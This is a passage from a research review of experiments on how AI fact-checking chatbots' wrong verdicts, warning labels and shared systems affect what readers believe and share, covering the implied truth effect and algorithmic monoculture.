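The threshold for true headlines is about 51% in the first experiment and 48% in the second. The threshold for false headlines is 37% and 24%. The chatbots in He's study scored well above all four. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored well above the thresholds for false headlines but not for true ones, where only three of its seven clear verdicts were right.

Accuracy probably does not explain the whole difference between the experiments. If He's participants had received the 2023 model's mix of verdicts and responded to each kind as they did in He's data, the gap between their trust in true and false headlines would still have widened, by 0.3 points in the first experiment and 0.9 in the second. With verdicts that were right 90% of the time and wrong 10%, it would have widened by 1.4 and 1.6 points. So low accuracy removes much of the benefit, but not all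 of it. He and colleagues suggest that their results were also better because their chatbot could search the web, their headlines were recent, and their participants could ask questions instead of reading a screenshot.

A false alarm lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. The change was about one point, or a quarter of the scale's range. This is the most important result for the premise that errors move belief only a little.

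That estimate has weaknesses. Everyone used a chatbot between their two ratings of the headlines, so the experiments cannot show how much ratings would have changed without one. The headlines that a chatbot gets wrong may also be unusual. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, and the harm from a wrong verdict may fade with time, as the benefit of fake-news warnings did in earlier research cited by He and colleagues.

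### Partisan reactions to a named system

Readers' reactions to a fact-check can depend on which AI system wrote it. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew that the checks came from Grok. There was no such partisan split when readers knew that the checks came from Perplexity.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether an AI system persuades people less when they are told it favours the other party. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held views on economic policy that most academic economists reject, for example about the benefits of rent control. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from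 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the other party and saw a picture of its chief executive with a politician from that party. The warning also made people argue more with ChatGPT.

This is evidence that readers do not accept everything an AI system tells them. But ChatGPT was defending the expert consensus in these conversations, so the warning made people less receptive to good advice. Distrust based on party makes every verdict less persuasive, which reduces both the harm from wrong verdicts and the benefit from correct ones. Even after the strongest warning, ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its effect.

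He and colleagues found much weaker political effects. Participants who thought that a chatbot was far from their own politics still followed it in most cases. The exception, in the first experiment, was that such a chatbot did less to raise trust in true headlines that also favoured the other side. The researchers instructed the chatbots to convey left- or right-leaning principles and marked each source's leaning with a coloured badge, and most participants recognized which side a chatbot was on. But the chatbots had no familiar brand, and the researchers did not tell participants outright that the chatbots were biased. A famous name or an explicit accusation of bias might have provoked more resistance.

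Partisan distrust may also be weakest among the people who use a system most. When He and colleagues let participants choose a chatbot in the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Grok's and Perplexity's users on X also split along partisan lines. If people tend to ask the system they already trust, scepticism will be more common among bystanders than among those who asked.

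### Confidence and detail

A wrong answer can be as detailed and as confident as a right one. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested how much these features change people's beliefs. They asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI response. The scale had no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side. A detailed response contained at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, while a brief one contained one source and one fact. The tone was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

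Participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of all cases. This figure understates the AI's influence, because the AI often agreed with them from the start. It disagreed with them on about 37% of the factual claims and half of the opinions, so they switched in nearly half of the cases where they could have.

Detailed responses were more persuasive than brief ones, and a neutral tone was more persuasive than a hesitant or emphatic one. On average, belief moved towards the AI's position by 15.6 points after a neutral response, 13.2 after an emphatic one and 10.6 after a hesitant one. The model used the neutral tone by default.

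The experiment shows that presentation can affect how much people change their beliefs, even when the AI's position stays the same. It does not show people adopting errors, because the AI was always right about the factual claims. Among participants, 84.7% had at least a bachelor's degree and 94.1% reported at least moderate trust in AI.

Participants did not change their belief in 22.1% of cases, and in another 19.3% they moved away from the AI's position. Some of the moves away happened because participants misread which side the AI was on. They did so in 9.8% of cases, and about three-quarters of those ended with a move away from its actual position. When the researchers instead used the position that participants thought the AI had taken, the share of moves away fell to 12.2%.

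People with weak initial beliefs changed their beliefs the most. This matters for breaking news, where AI systems make many of their errors and readers have had little time to form a view. A wrong verdict on a new video may therefore change more minds than a wrong verdict on a long-running dispute.

A system may still do harm when it admits it is unsure. A hesitant tone reduced the AI's influence in Wu's experiment, but the effect of an "unsure" answer is less predictable. It raised belief in false headlines in the 2023 experiment, although that result rests on two headlines. In He's experiments, an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 and 0.66 points. It lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in one experiment and raised it by 0.19 in the other.

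### An assistant that is always wrong

Most people who use a chatbot use it repeatedly, so they could learn from its mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with psychology students. The students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and stated how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. (The first two experiments also had a group for whom it was right half the time.)

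In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with them. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right until then, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, students never learned the correct answers, and the assistant's record made almost no difference (90% and 89%). These rates are high partly because the researchers chose a final question that each student was unsure about. They estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

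The third experiment was a harder test of the assistant, which always argued for the wrong answer to the final question. That question was the one each student had already answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Some of the 420 students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. The researchers also randomly chose which students learned the correct answers along the way.

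| Form of advice | Students learned the correct answers? | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Almost half of the students who were not given the correct answers gave up a right answer after talking to an assistant that had been wrong every time. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that students trusted the bad assistant more, but they did not learn to trust it less either. People who ask whether a claim is true are usually in a similar position, because they seldom get an independent answer right afterwards. Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of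 mistakes.

Students who were shown the correct answers learned quickly, which supports the view that people can protect themselves. But the same feedback made the good assistant more dangerous the one time it was wrong, when it talked 67% of students out of a correct answer. The first two premises of the everyday argument are therefore in tension, because if a system makes fewer errors and people notice, each remaining error may persuade more of them. By these figures, an error from the trusted assistant was about three times as persuasive, so total harm would still fall if the better system made less than a third as many errors. Two real systems would differ less than an assistant that is always right and one that is always wrong.

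Ordinary verdicts probably change beliefs less than the experiment suggests. The assistant was trying to persuade students, including with false information, which a fact-checking chatbot normally is not. The students also could not look anything up. The one-line hints persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for the conversations, and a short reply on X may be closer to a hint. But a reply usually gives at least one reason, and a reader may know much less about the claim than the students thought they knew about their best question.

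### How well readers filter out wrong verdicts

Readers can often tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones when they have something to check them against. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, with an AI system's verdicts and stated certainty. Participants could open two documents on which each verdict was based, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used it 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong.

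That filter is useful, but it also removes many right verdicts. Suppose a system is wrong about 10% of claims and its readers behave like these participants. They would adopt a wrong verdict on 3.6% of claims instead of 10%, but they would also decline to use a right verdict on 24% of claims. Declining did not necessarily mean rejecting the verdict, since participants could also decline because they wanted more information.

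Warren and colleagues also tested whether explanations make people too trusting. One group read the AI's reasons for its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third got no real explanation. The groups relied on wrong verdicts 39.5%, 32.1% and 35.5% of the time, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. The explanations quoted or summarized the documents and were not written to deceive. Some participants said the explanations helped them notice mistakes in the AI's reasoning.

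Jones's students could filter out some bad advice even without documents. In their first conversation, before the assistant had any record, it persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This exploratory result combines the first two experiments. The difference disappeared on the final questions in those experiments, where students had little confidence in their own answers. Knowledge of the subject seems to let people recognize a bad argument, and people who ask a chatbot about a claim may lack that knowledge.

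Readers also resist misses better than false alarms. In experiments by He and colleagues, calling a false headline true (a miss) changed belief between a third and three-fifths as much as correctly calling it false. Calling a true headline false (a false alarm) changed belief about as much as correctly calling it true. One possible reason is that people are already suspicious of news they see online. He and colleagues cite research showing that people are better at recognizing false news than true news, so a warning may confirm a doubt they already had. If this pattern is general, tests that use only false claims leave out the errors that change belief the most.

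Some readers also ignore correct verdicts. In the optional condition of the 2023 experiment, participants who opened ChatGPT's fact-check of a false headline were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who did not, even though ChatGPT had correctly called it false. Participants chose which fact-checks to open, so the fact-checks may not have caused the difference. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation or to see whether the AI was wrong. Some users who tag Grok under a post may have the same motive, and a verdict, right or wrong, is unlikely to change their beliefs much.

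The strongest evidence of careful reading comes from Warren's experiment, which made it easy to check the sources. The two documents for each claim were in the same window as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were links to other websites, and only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Community Notes also link to their evidence, so many readers probably judge a note by its text alone.

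## What readers infer when a claim carries no label

Most claims that people read online carry no verdict. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that X users had asked Grok about, and only 3.3% of them displayed a Community Note. If readers take the absence of a warning as a sign that a claim is true, labelling some claims also makes them more likely to believe the rest, which is called the implied truth effect. This matters for the premise that each error moves belief only a little, because a false claim that the system misses could be more convincing than it would be on a site with no labels.

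### Why a missing label can be evidence

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, described the effect and showed that a perfectly rational reader would display it. Their model uses Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a belief should change in response to new evidence. The reader starts with a belief p that a claim is true, and has three further estimates:

- c, the chance that someone has checked the claim;
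- a, the chance that a checker wrongly labels a true claim false (the false-alarm rate);
- b, the chance that a checker lets a false claim pass (the miss rate).

Only claims that a checker judges false receive a label. A true claim therefore stays unlabelled with probability 1 − ca, and a false claim with probability 1 − c(1 − b). By Bayes' rule,

belief in an unlabelled claim = p(1 − ca) / [p(1 − ca) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − b))]

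This is higher than p whenever a is smaller than 1 − b, that is, whenever checkers are more likely to label a false claim than a true one. Anyone who thinks fact-checkers do better than chance should therefore trust unlabelled claims slightly more than before.

The size of the increase depends heavily on coverage. The table assumes that half of all claims are true, that checkers wrongly label 5% of the true claims they examine, and that they miss 10% of the false ones.

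| Claims checked | Belief in an unlabelled claim | False claims left unlabelled | Average belief in all false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 64% | 41% |
| 90% | 83% | 19% | 20% |
| All | 90% | 10% | 14% |

(The last column includes labelled false claims, which the reader believes with a probability of about 5%.)

Human fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post, while an AI system could in principle check almost everything in a feed. In this example, raising coverage from 40% to 90% cuts the number of unlabelled false claims by more than two-thirds and halves the reader's average belief in false claims. Wider checking therefore helps this reader overall, but it also makes the remaining errors more convincing, since the reader now gives each unlabelled false claim an 83% chance of being true instead of 60%.

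### When the inference misleads

The reader in the table is right on average, because of the unlabelled claims they judge 83% likely to be true, 83% are true. The inference misleads readers, on average, only if they overestimate how many claims the system checks or how accurately it checks them.

Suppose checkers examine 40% of claims but a reader assumes they examine 90%. The reader then gives unlabelled claims an 83% chance of being true, when the correct figure is 60%. The reader's average belief in false claims is 55%, compared with 50% without any labels. For a reader who assumes 90% coverage, labels increase average belief in false claims if checkers examine fewer than about half of claims.

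Accuracy is harder to judge than coverage because misses are unevenly spread. Full Fact's trial found that chatbots' major errors were mostly about photographs and videos. A system might check everything and miss 10% of false claims overall, but half of the false claims about new videos. A reader who knows only the overall rate would give an unlabelled video a 90% chance of matching its caption, but the correct figure is 66%. Readers can therefore know a system's average accuracy exactly and still trust it too much on breaking news.

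On X, readers should infer almost nothing from a missing Community Note. Among posts that users asked Grok about, Wack and Warren found displayed notes on 7.0% of those Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts were all correct, the absence of a note would raise a 50% chance that a post is true to only about 51%. A missing note is even weaker evidence when a post is new. Of the 968 posts that had a displayed note when the researchers collected their data, only 55 had one when a user first asked Grok about them. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question.

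### Two experiments with unlabelled headlines

Pennycook and colleagues tested whether readers make this inference. In the summer of 2017, they showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines in the format of Facebook posts. A control group saw no labels. For the other group, six of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a warning Facebook had recently introduced. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers rescaled. The results below are in points out of 100.

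The warning lowered the average rating of labelled false headlines from 22.0 to 18.7. Ratings of unlabelled headlines rose from 22.0 to 22.9 for false ones and from 53.0 to 54.2 for true ones. Across both kinds, the increase was 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.8), or about a third of the warning's direct effect.

The one-point increase is much smaller than the model would predict. In the group that saw warnings, 12 of the 18 unlabelled headlines were true, so a reader who understood the scheme could have raised their estimate of the chance that such a headline was true from 50% to 67%. But the warning was easy to overlook, and only 21.5% of the participants asked thought unlabelled headlines had passed a check.

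The second experiment, in 2019, used a much more obvious warning and asked about sharing instead of belief. Its 1,568 participants all used social media and were willing to share political content. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw "FALSE" in red across the pictures of 12 of the false headlines. Another group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines. The instructions explained the labels and said that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines.

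| Headline | Would consider sharing: no labels | Only "FALSE" labels | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labelled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, labelled | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had labels, willingness to share unlabelled false headlines rose by 6.4 points, almost half as much as it fell for labelled ones. The increase disappeared when true headlines also had labels. This is what the model predicts, because if every checked claim has a label, an unlabelled claim must be unchecked:

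p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − c)] = p

Participants' explanations fit this account. Among those who saw only "FALSE" labels, 38.3% thought that unlabelled headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0% of those who also saw "TRUE" labels. The model does not explain why the second group shared unlabelled headlines less than the control group did. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that factors other than perceived accuracy, such as concern for reputation, also matter.

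### Whether the labels still helped

The labels in the sharing experiment did far more good than harm. Across labelled and unlabelled headlines combined, "FALSE" labels reduced willingness to share false headlines from 29.8% to 21.1% and increased it for true headlines from 40.9% to 44.5%. The gap between true and false headlines grew from 11 to 23 points. Adding "TRUE" labels widened it to 26 points.

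Three-quarters of the false headlines had a warning, however, which is far more than on a real platform. Pennycook and colleagues calculate that warnings would increase the average belief in false news, and its spread, if fewer than a third of false headlines carried them. The sharing figures lead to a similar threshold. If a share f of false headlines has a warning, the average change in sharing is

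−13.7f + 6.4(1 − f)

which is zero when f is about 0.32. The ratings in the belief experiment give a lower threshold, of about a fifth.

Notes appear on only 7% of the questioned posts on X that Grok judged false, well below either threshold. But the calculation assumes that unlabelled headlines gain just as much when labels are rare, and the model implies that they gain less. The harm on X should be close to zero if readers notice how rare notes are, but it could outweigh the benefit if they assume that someone has looked at most posts. Each of the two experiments used a single level of coverage, so the data can't show how readers adjust to changes in coverage.

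Unlabelled true claims benefit too, so more belief in false claims does not always mean less discernment. In the belief experiment, true headlines gained slightly more than unlabelled false ones (1.2 points against 0.9), so the average gap in belief between true and false headlines would not have narrowed even with very few warnings. In the sharing experiment, unlabelled false headlines gained more than true ones, so very few warnings could have narrowed the gap in sharing.

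Warning labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers, according to experiments by Cameron Martel and David Rand summarized in MIT IDE's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). But warnings typically appear only on plainly false stories. Pennycook and colleagues point out that this may make slanted accounts of real events, or conspiracy theories built from true facts, seem more credible. An AI system that judges only whether a claim is literally true could have the same effect.

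### Experiments that found no significant spillover

Other researchers have looked for a spillover effect of labels on unlabelled items and have not found a significant one. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, recruited 2,994 Americans in May 2017. Apart from one comparison group, participants saw three true headlines and six false ones. In some groups, four of the false headlines had a tag that read either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by two fact-checking organisations. The share of people who accepted a false headline as accurate fell from 29% to 19% with the "Disputed" tag and to 16% with "Rated false". Belief in the two untagged false headlines did not change significantly.

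Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested comments by ordinary users. In 2021, they showed nine Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Six of the posts were false. Some participants saw a short comment debunking four of the false posts, with or without a link to a fact-check. The comments had no significant effect on belief in the other two false posts or in the true ones.

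Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in total. Most of their labels said that AI had generated a headline, and these had no significant effect on headlines without labels. One group saw "False" labels instead, and its belief in unlabelled true headlines did not change significantly. Every false headline shown to this group had a label, so the experiment could not test belief in false headlines that a fact-checker had missed.

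Converting the results to a common scale makes these experiments look less contradictory.

| Experiment | Label on other items | Change in rating of unlabelled items (points out of 100) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, belief | "Disputed" | +1.1 (true and false) | Yes |
| Clayton and colleagues | "Disputed" | +0.7 (false) | No |
| Clayton and colleagues | "Rated false" | +1.3 (false) | No |
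| Altay, Andı and colleagues | User comment | +1.3 (false) | No |
| Altay, Andı and colleagues | User comment with link | −2.0 (false) | No |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | "AI-generated" | +0.8 (true and false; belief and sharing combined) | No |

Four of the five non-significant estimates are close to the significant one. Clayton and colleagues say their experiment was too imprecise to detect an effect of this size. Their 95% confidence interval for the "Disputed" tag runs from about −2 to +4 points, and the one from Altay and Gilardi's second experiment runs from about −1 to +2. The null results are therefore compatible with a one-point increase in belief, but they make a large increase unlikely under these conditions.

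Some of the differences between the experiments also follow from the model. A comment from a single user gives readers little reason to think that anyone has checked the other posts, so their estimate of c should hardly change. The comments also had weak direct effects, lowering belief in the posts they debunked by 0.01 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale, depending on the country and whether there was a link. If the spillover were again a third of the direct effect, it would be at most 0.05 points, which is hard to detect.

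An "AI-generated" label describes a headline's origin, not its truth. Altay and Gilardi suggest that people already assume humans wrote unlabelled headlines. If so, a missing label gives them no new information. The largest effect came from the sharing experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, who instead used a prominent verdict and stated explicitly that fact-checkers had examined most of the headlines.

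### Labels on AI-generated images

Labels about a picture's origin can nevertheless have effects beyond the picture itself. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a caption. There were six posts for each combination of true or false claim and human-made or AI-generated picture. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI-generated picture, and the last saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

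The labels helped people reject false claims with AI-generated pictures. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the picture was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But the groups that saw labels were more likely than the control group to believe false claims with human-made pictures (P = 0.002), most of which were unlabelled. They were also less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just significant (P = 0.046).

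This pattern suggests that participants treated a label about a picture's origin as a verdict on the claim. That could matter in cases like the Glasgow fire video, where only the caption was false, so an accurate system would not have labelled it. If people take a missing AI label as reassurance, labels could make real pictures with false captions more convincing.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer several possible reasons why their result differs from Altay and Gilardi's. Pictures may affect readers differently from text. Readers may expect the platform to label everything false, which would be an implied truth effect. Or the labels may draw attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks such as photographs taken out of context. A simpler difference is that when a picture is the evidence for a claim, learning that it is AI-generated weakens the claim directly, whereas an AI-written headline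 can be as accurate as a human one. Readers may therefore have had better reason to connect the label with truth, and to draw a conclusion when it was missing.

Readers may make a similar inference within a single text. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights fallacious reasoning on web pages. One participant said the highlights may lead people to assume that everything else is fine. This is only one person's remark, but it matters for chatbots that check long texts.

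### Warnings that lower belief in true claims

Warnings can also have the opposite effect and make people doubt true claims. In the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, some participants first saw a general message about misleading articles, with tips for spotting them, modelled on one that Facebook had shown its users. The message lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 on the four-point scale and in true headlines by 0.12. Both effects are small, but if they are accurate, the message made people more suspicious without helping them tell true headlines from false ones.

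Specific tags did not have this effect and may even have prevented it. Among people who had seen the general message, those who also saw "Rated false" tags on some false headlines rated true headlines about 0.17 higher than those who saw no tags. Perhaps people learned from the tags which headlines to distrust, so they had less reason to distrust all of them. The evidence that tags prevented the effect is thin, because it comes from one of several comparisons and the corresponding interaction for "Disputed" tags was not significant.

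The problem extends beyond general messages. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments from 2024 in which fact-checking, media literacy training and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. If some readers become more trusting of unlabelled claims while others become more suspicious, the two effects could partly cancel out, and an experiment could find no average change in belief.

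A false alarm lowers belief in a true claim more directly, which researchers call the "tainted truth" effect. In experiments by Altay and Gilardi, mistakenly labeling a human-written headline "AI-generated" reduced its perceived accuracy by an average of 2.1 percentage points and readers' willingness to share it by 3.6. A "False" label had a much larger effect, 9.3 points, on the false headlines it was meant for.

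Labelling some true claims as true can also make people less willing to share the rest. In Pennycook and colleagues' sharing experiment, "TRUE" labels made people more willing to share the headlines that had them, but willingness to share true headlines without them fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. On a real platform, this could reduce sharing of accurate reports that are too new for anyone to have confirmed.

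### Many of the posts that users doubt are true

A system that only warns doesn't help people who wrongly doubt a true claim. Such doubts seem common, since Grok judged 51.4% of the questioned posts it ruled on to be true. The median respondent in Wack and Warren's survey of 1,000 American adults expected a similar share, between 45% and 54%.

Grok makes mistakes, but the estimate that about half the posts were true would hold despite many of them. If Grok misjudged 10% of true posts and 10% of false ones, the real share of true posts would be just under 52%. Uneven errors would matter more. If Grok accepted 20% of false posts but rejected only 5% of true ones, the real share would be 42%. Wack and Warren got 50.2% when they used verdicts from Perplexity's model as the standard for a sample of the posts. The data come from one bot over two months and do not show whether users accepted the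 answers.

Community Notes cannot settle such doubts, because X does not display notes that confirm a post. In March 2022, X stopped giving these notes a status based on ratings, after finding that raters often considered them unnecessary. It later resumed, but confirming notes still cannot get the "Helpful" status required for display. Raters now seem to value them. On the questioned posts, 60.6% of ratings of confirming notes were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. X plans to make confirming notes eligible, according to its documentation, but for now AI note writers can only flag posts as misleading.

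Professional fact-checkers also publish few confirmations. In the archive that Wack and Warren analysed, true verdicts fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, is an exception and rated 73.7% of claims true. The low share elsewhere may therefore reflect how fact-checkers choose claims more than what the public wants to know.

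Confirmations could raise belief in true claims, as human fact-checks did in DeVerna's experiment, and make it clearer that an unlabelled claim simply hasn't been checked. But they might also lend credibility to posts that are accurate yet misleading in context. Wack and Warren recommend testing for this before platforms adopt confirmations.

### A bot that answers on request and a system that labels a feed

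Grok's replies should create a weaker implied truth effect than labels on a feed, because Grok answers only when someone asks. When a post has no reply, the obvious explanation is that nobody asked, so readers have little reason to think it passed a check. Grok also confirms some claims and rejects others. Of the 24,439 questioned posts with an answer in Wack and Warren's data, Grok judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false. This mix resembles the condition with both "TRUE" and "FALSE" labels, in which the effect disappeared.

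None of these experiments tested a reply bot. The closest is the study of user comments, which, like a bot's replies, appeared under some posts and not others. The comments had no significant spillover, but they came from ordinary users and only debunked claims, so they are an imperfect substitute for Grok.

The implied truth effect could still occur inside an answer. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot to check a long article, and the chatbot points out two errors. The reader knows that the chatbot received the whole text, and may conclude that the rest is correct. In terms of the model, the reader's estimate of c is close to 1 for every sentence, although the chatbot may have checked only a few. An error the chatbot missed could then be more convincing than the same claim in an article that nobody had checked.

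Answering on request helps only people who already have doubts or who happen to see the reply. Someone who confidently believes a false post has no reason to ask, but a label on the post would reach them too. Requests do, however, direct the bot to the claims people are unsure about. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok gave about 30 answers for every questioned post that displayed a note.

Missing a false claim therefore has different consequences in the two systems. A reply bot that misses one misleads the person who asked and anyone else who reads the reply. When a system checks every post in a feed and labels only the false ones, a missing label amounts to a verdict of "true" for everyone who sees the post. The platform could avoid this by marking posts that the system has not checked or cannot judge. But the experiment with "TRUE" labels suggests that people might then be less willing to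 share accurate news that has not yet been confirmed.

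## What happens when many people rely on the same system

If a million people each get five facts out of 100 wrong, the public may be well informed or badly misled, depending on whether everyone gets the same five wrong. The everyday argument assumes that errors are independent and average out, which is plausible if people rely on many advisers whose mistakes are unrelated, but not if they all ask the same one.

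### A million readers and 100 claims

Suppose a million readers each ask an adviser about the same 100 claims and believe the answers, and every adviser is wrong about 5% of the claims. If each reader has a separate adviser and the advisers err independently, about 50,000 readers are wrong about each claim. That number hardly varies, because its standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 218. If all readers share one adviser, they are all wrong about the same five claims.

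| | Separate advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs per reader | 5 on average | 5 |
| Wrong beliefs in total | About 5 million | 5 million |
| Readers who are wrong about a claim | About 50,000 on every claim | 1 million on five claims, none on the rest |
| Claims on which the majority is wrong | 0 | 5 |

An accuracy test would give the same result in both cases, and so would an experiment on the average change in belief.

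A few independent advisers are enough to make it rare for most readers to be wrong about a claim. If five advisers each have a fifth of the readers and each errs on 5% of claims, the majority is wrong about once in 860 claims, because at least three advisers must err on the same one. But if one adviser has more than half of the readers, the majority is wrong whenever that adviser is, however many smaller ones exist.

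Real readers don't believe every verdict. If a wrong verdict changes one mind in eight, roughly the rate for false alarms in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, a shared adviser changes 125,000 minds on each of five claims, while separate advisers change 6,250 on each of 100 claims. The total is again the same, but only the shared adviser's shift, 12.5 percentage points rather than 0.6, is large enough to turn a 55% majority into a minority.

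### Harms that depend on how errors are distributed

For some harms, only the total number of wrong beliefs matters. If a wrong verdict leads someone to buy a useless remedy, they lose the same amount whether or not their neighbours bought it too.

Panics are different because they have a threshold. A bank may be able to repay 50,000 frightened customers but not a million. With separate advisers, a false rumour about the bank never frightens more than about 50,000 people. With a shared adviser, the rumour usually frightens nobody, but if the adviser judges it true, it frightens all million customers and the bank fails.

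In an election, errors can cancel out. Suppose that misjudging 50 of the 100 claims would hurt one candidate and misjudging the other 50 would hurt the rival. Suppose also that for each error, the candidate it hurts loses one vote for every 50 readers who believe it. With separate advisers, each candidate loses about 50,000 votes and the result hardly changes. A shared adviser that makes five errors can't hurt both candidates equally, because five is odd. One candidate loses at least 20,000 more votes than the other, which is enough to decide a close race.

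When the claims are accusations, either separate advisers or a shared one can do more harm. If each claim accuses a different person of lying, separate advisers give 100 innocent people about 50,000 accusers each, while a shared adviser gives five people a million accusers each. If 50,000 accusers are enough to end a career, the separate advisers do more harm. But each of their victims still has 950,000 potential defenders, while the shared adviser's victims have none.

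Independent errors are also easier to discover. A misled reader who asks a neighbour has a 95% chance of hearing the right answer if the neighbour has a separate adviser. If they share an adviser, the neighbour repeats the error, and the reader may take this as confirmation. But a shared adviser has the advantage that a single repair can fix the error for all future readers.

### When a more accurate shared algorithm gives worse results

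People often adopt a shared system because it is better than what they had. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a group can still end up worse off under "algorithmic monoculture", where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is available to both. The human rankings are independent of each other, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. The theorem needs two conditions:

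- **Preference for the first position:** when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking is still better on average than the second candidate in that ranking.
- **Preference for weaker competition:** the firm that chooses second gets a better candidate, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm prefers whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if they both used human evaluators. The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or a human. The rival's algorithm takes better candidates than a human would have, so when both firms use it, both do worse than if neither did. If the algorithm is slightly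 more accurate, both firms strictly prefer it but still do worse than if they both used humans.

The conditions do not always hold. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that they hold for one standard model of ranking errors, the Mallows model, and for three candidates when the errors follow a bell curve or a similar distribution. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The loss can also be small. It is about 4% in one example with three candidates, and in another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, but leaves the question open for Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 model.

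The theorem does not apply directly to truth-judging systems, because firms compete for candidates, while any number of readers can believe the same true claim. If the million readers switched to a shared adviser with an error rate of 3%, they would hold 3 million wrong beliefs instead of 5 million. Newsrooms fit the model better. If they all asked the same chatbot which rumours to investigate, they could all pass over the same true story.

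### Averages of correlated judgements

Most real cases lie between full independence and a single adviser. Suppose that n judgements each have variance s², a measure of how widely they scatter, and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum is ns² plus rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

If r is 0, the variance is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If r is 1, averaging doesn't reduce the variance, which stays at s². For any value in between, the variance approaches rs² as n grows. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the formula to AI systems that vote on an answer and concludes that adding more systems does not by itself make the majority reliable.

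The same formula gives an effective number of judgements, n/[1 + (n − 1)r], which is the number of independent judgements that would have the same variance. *RoPoLL* (2026) points out that this number levels off at 1/r as n grows.

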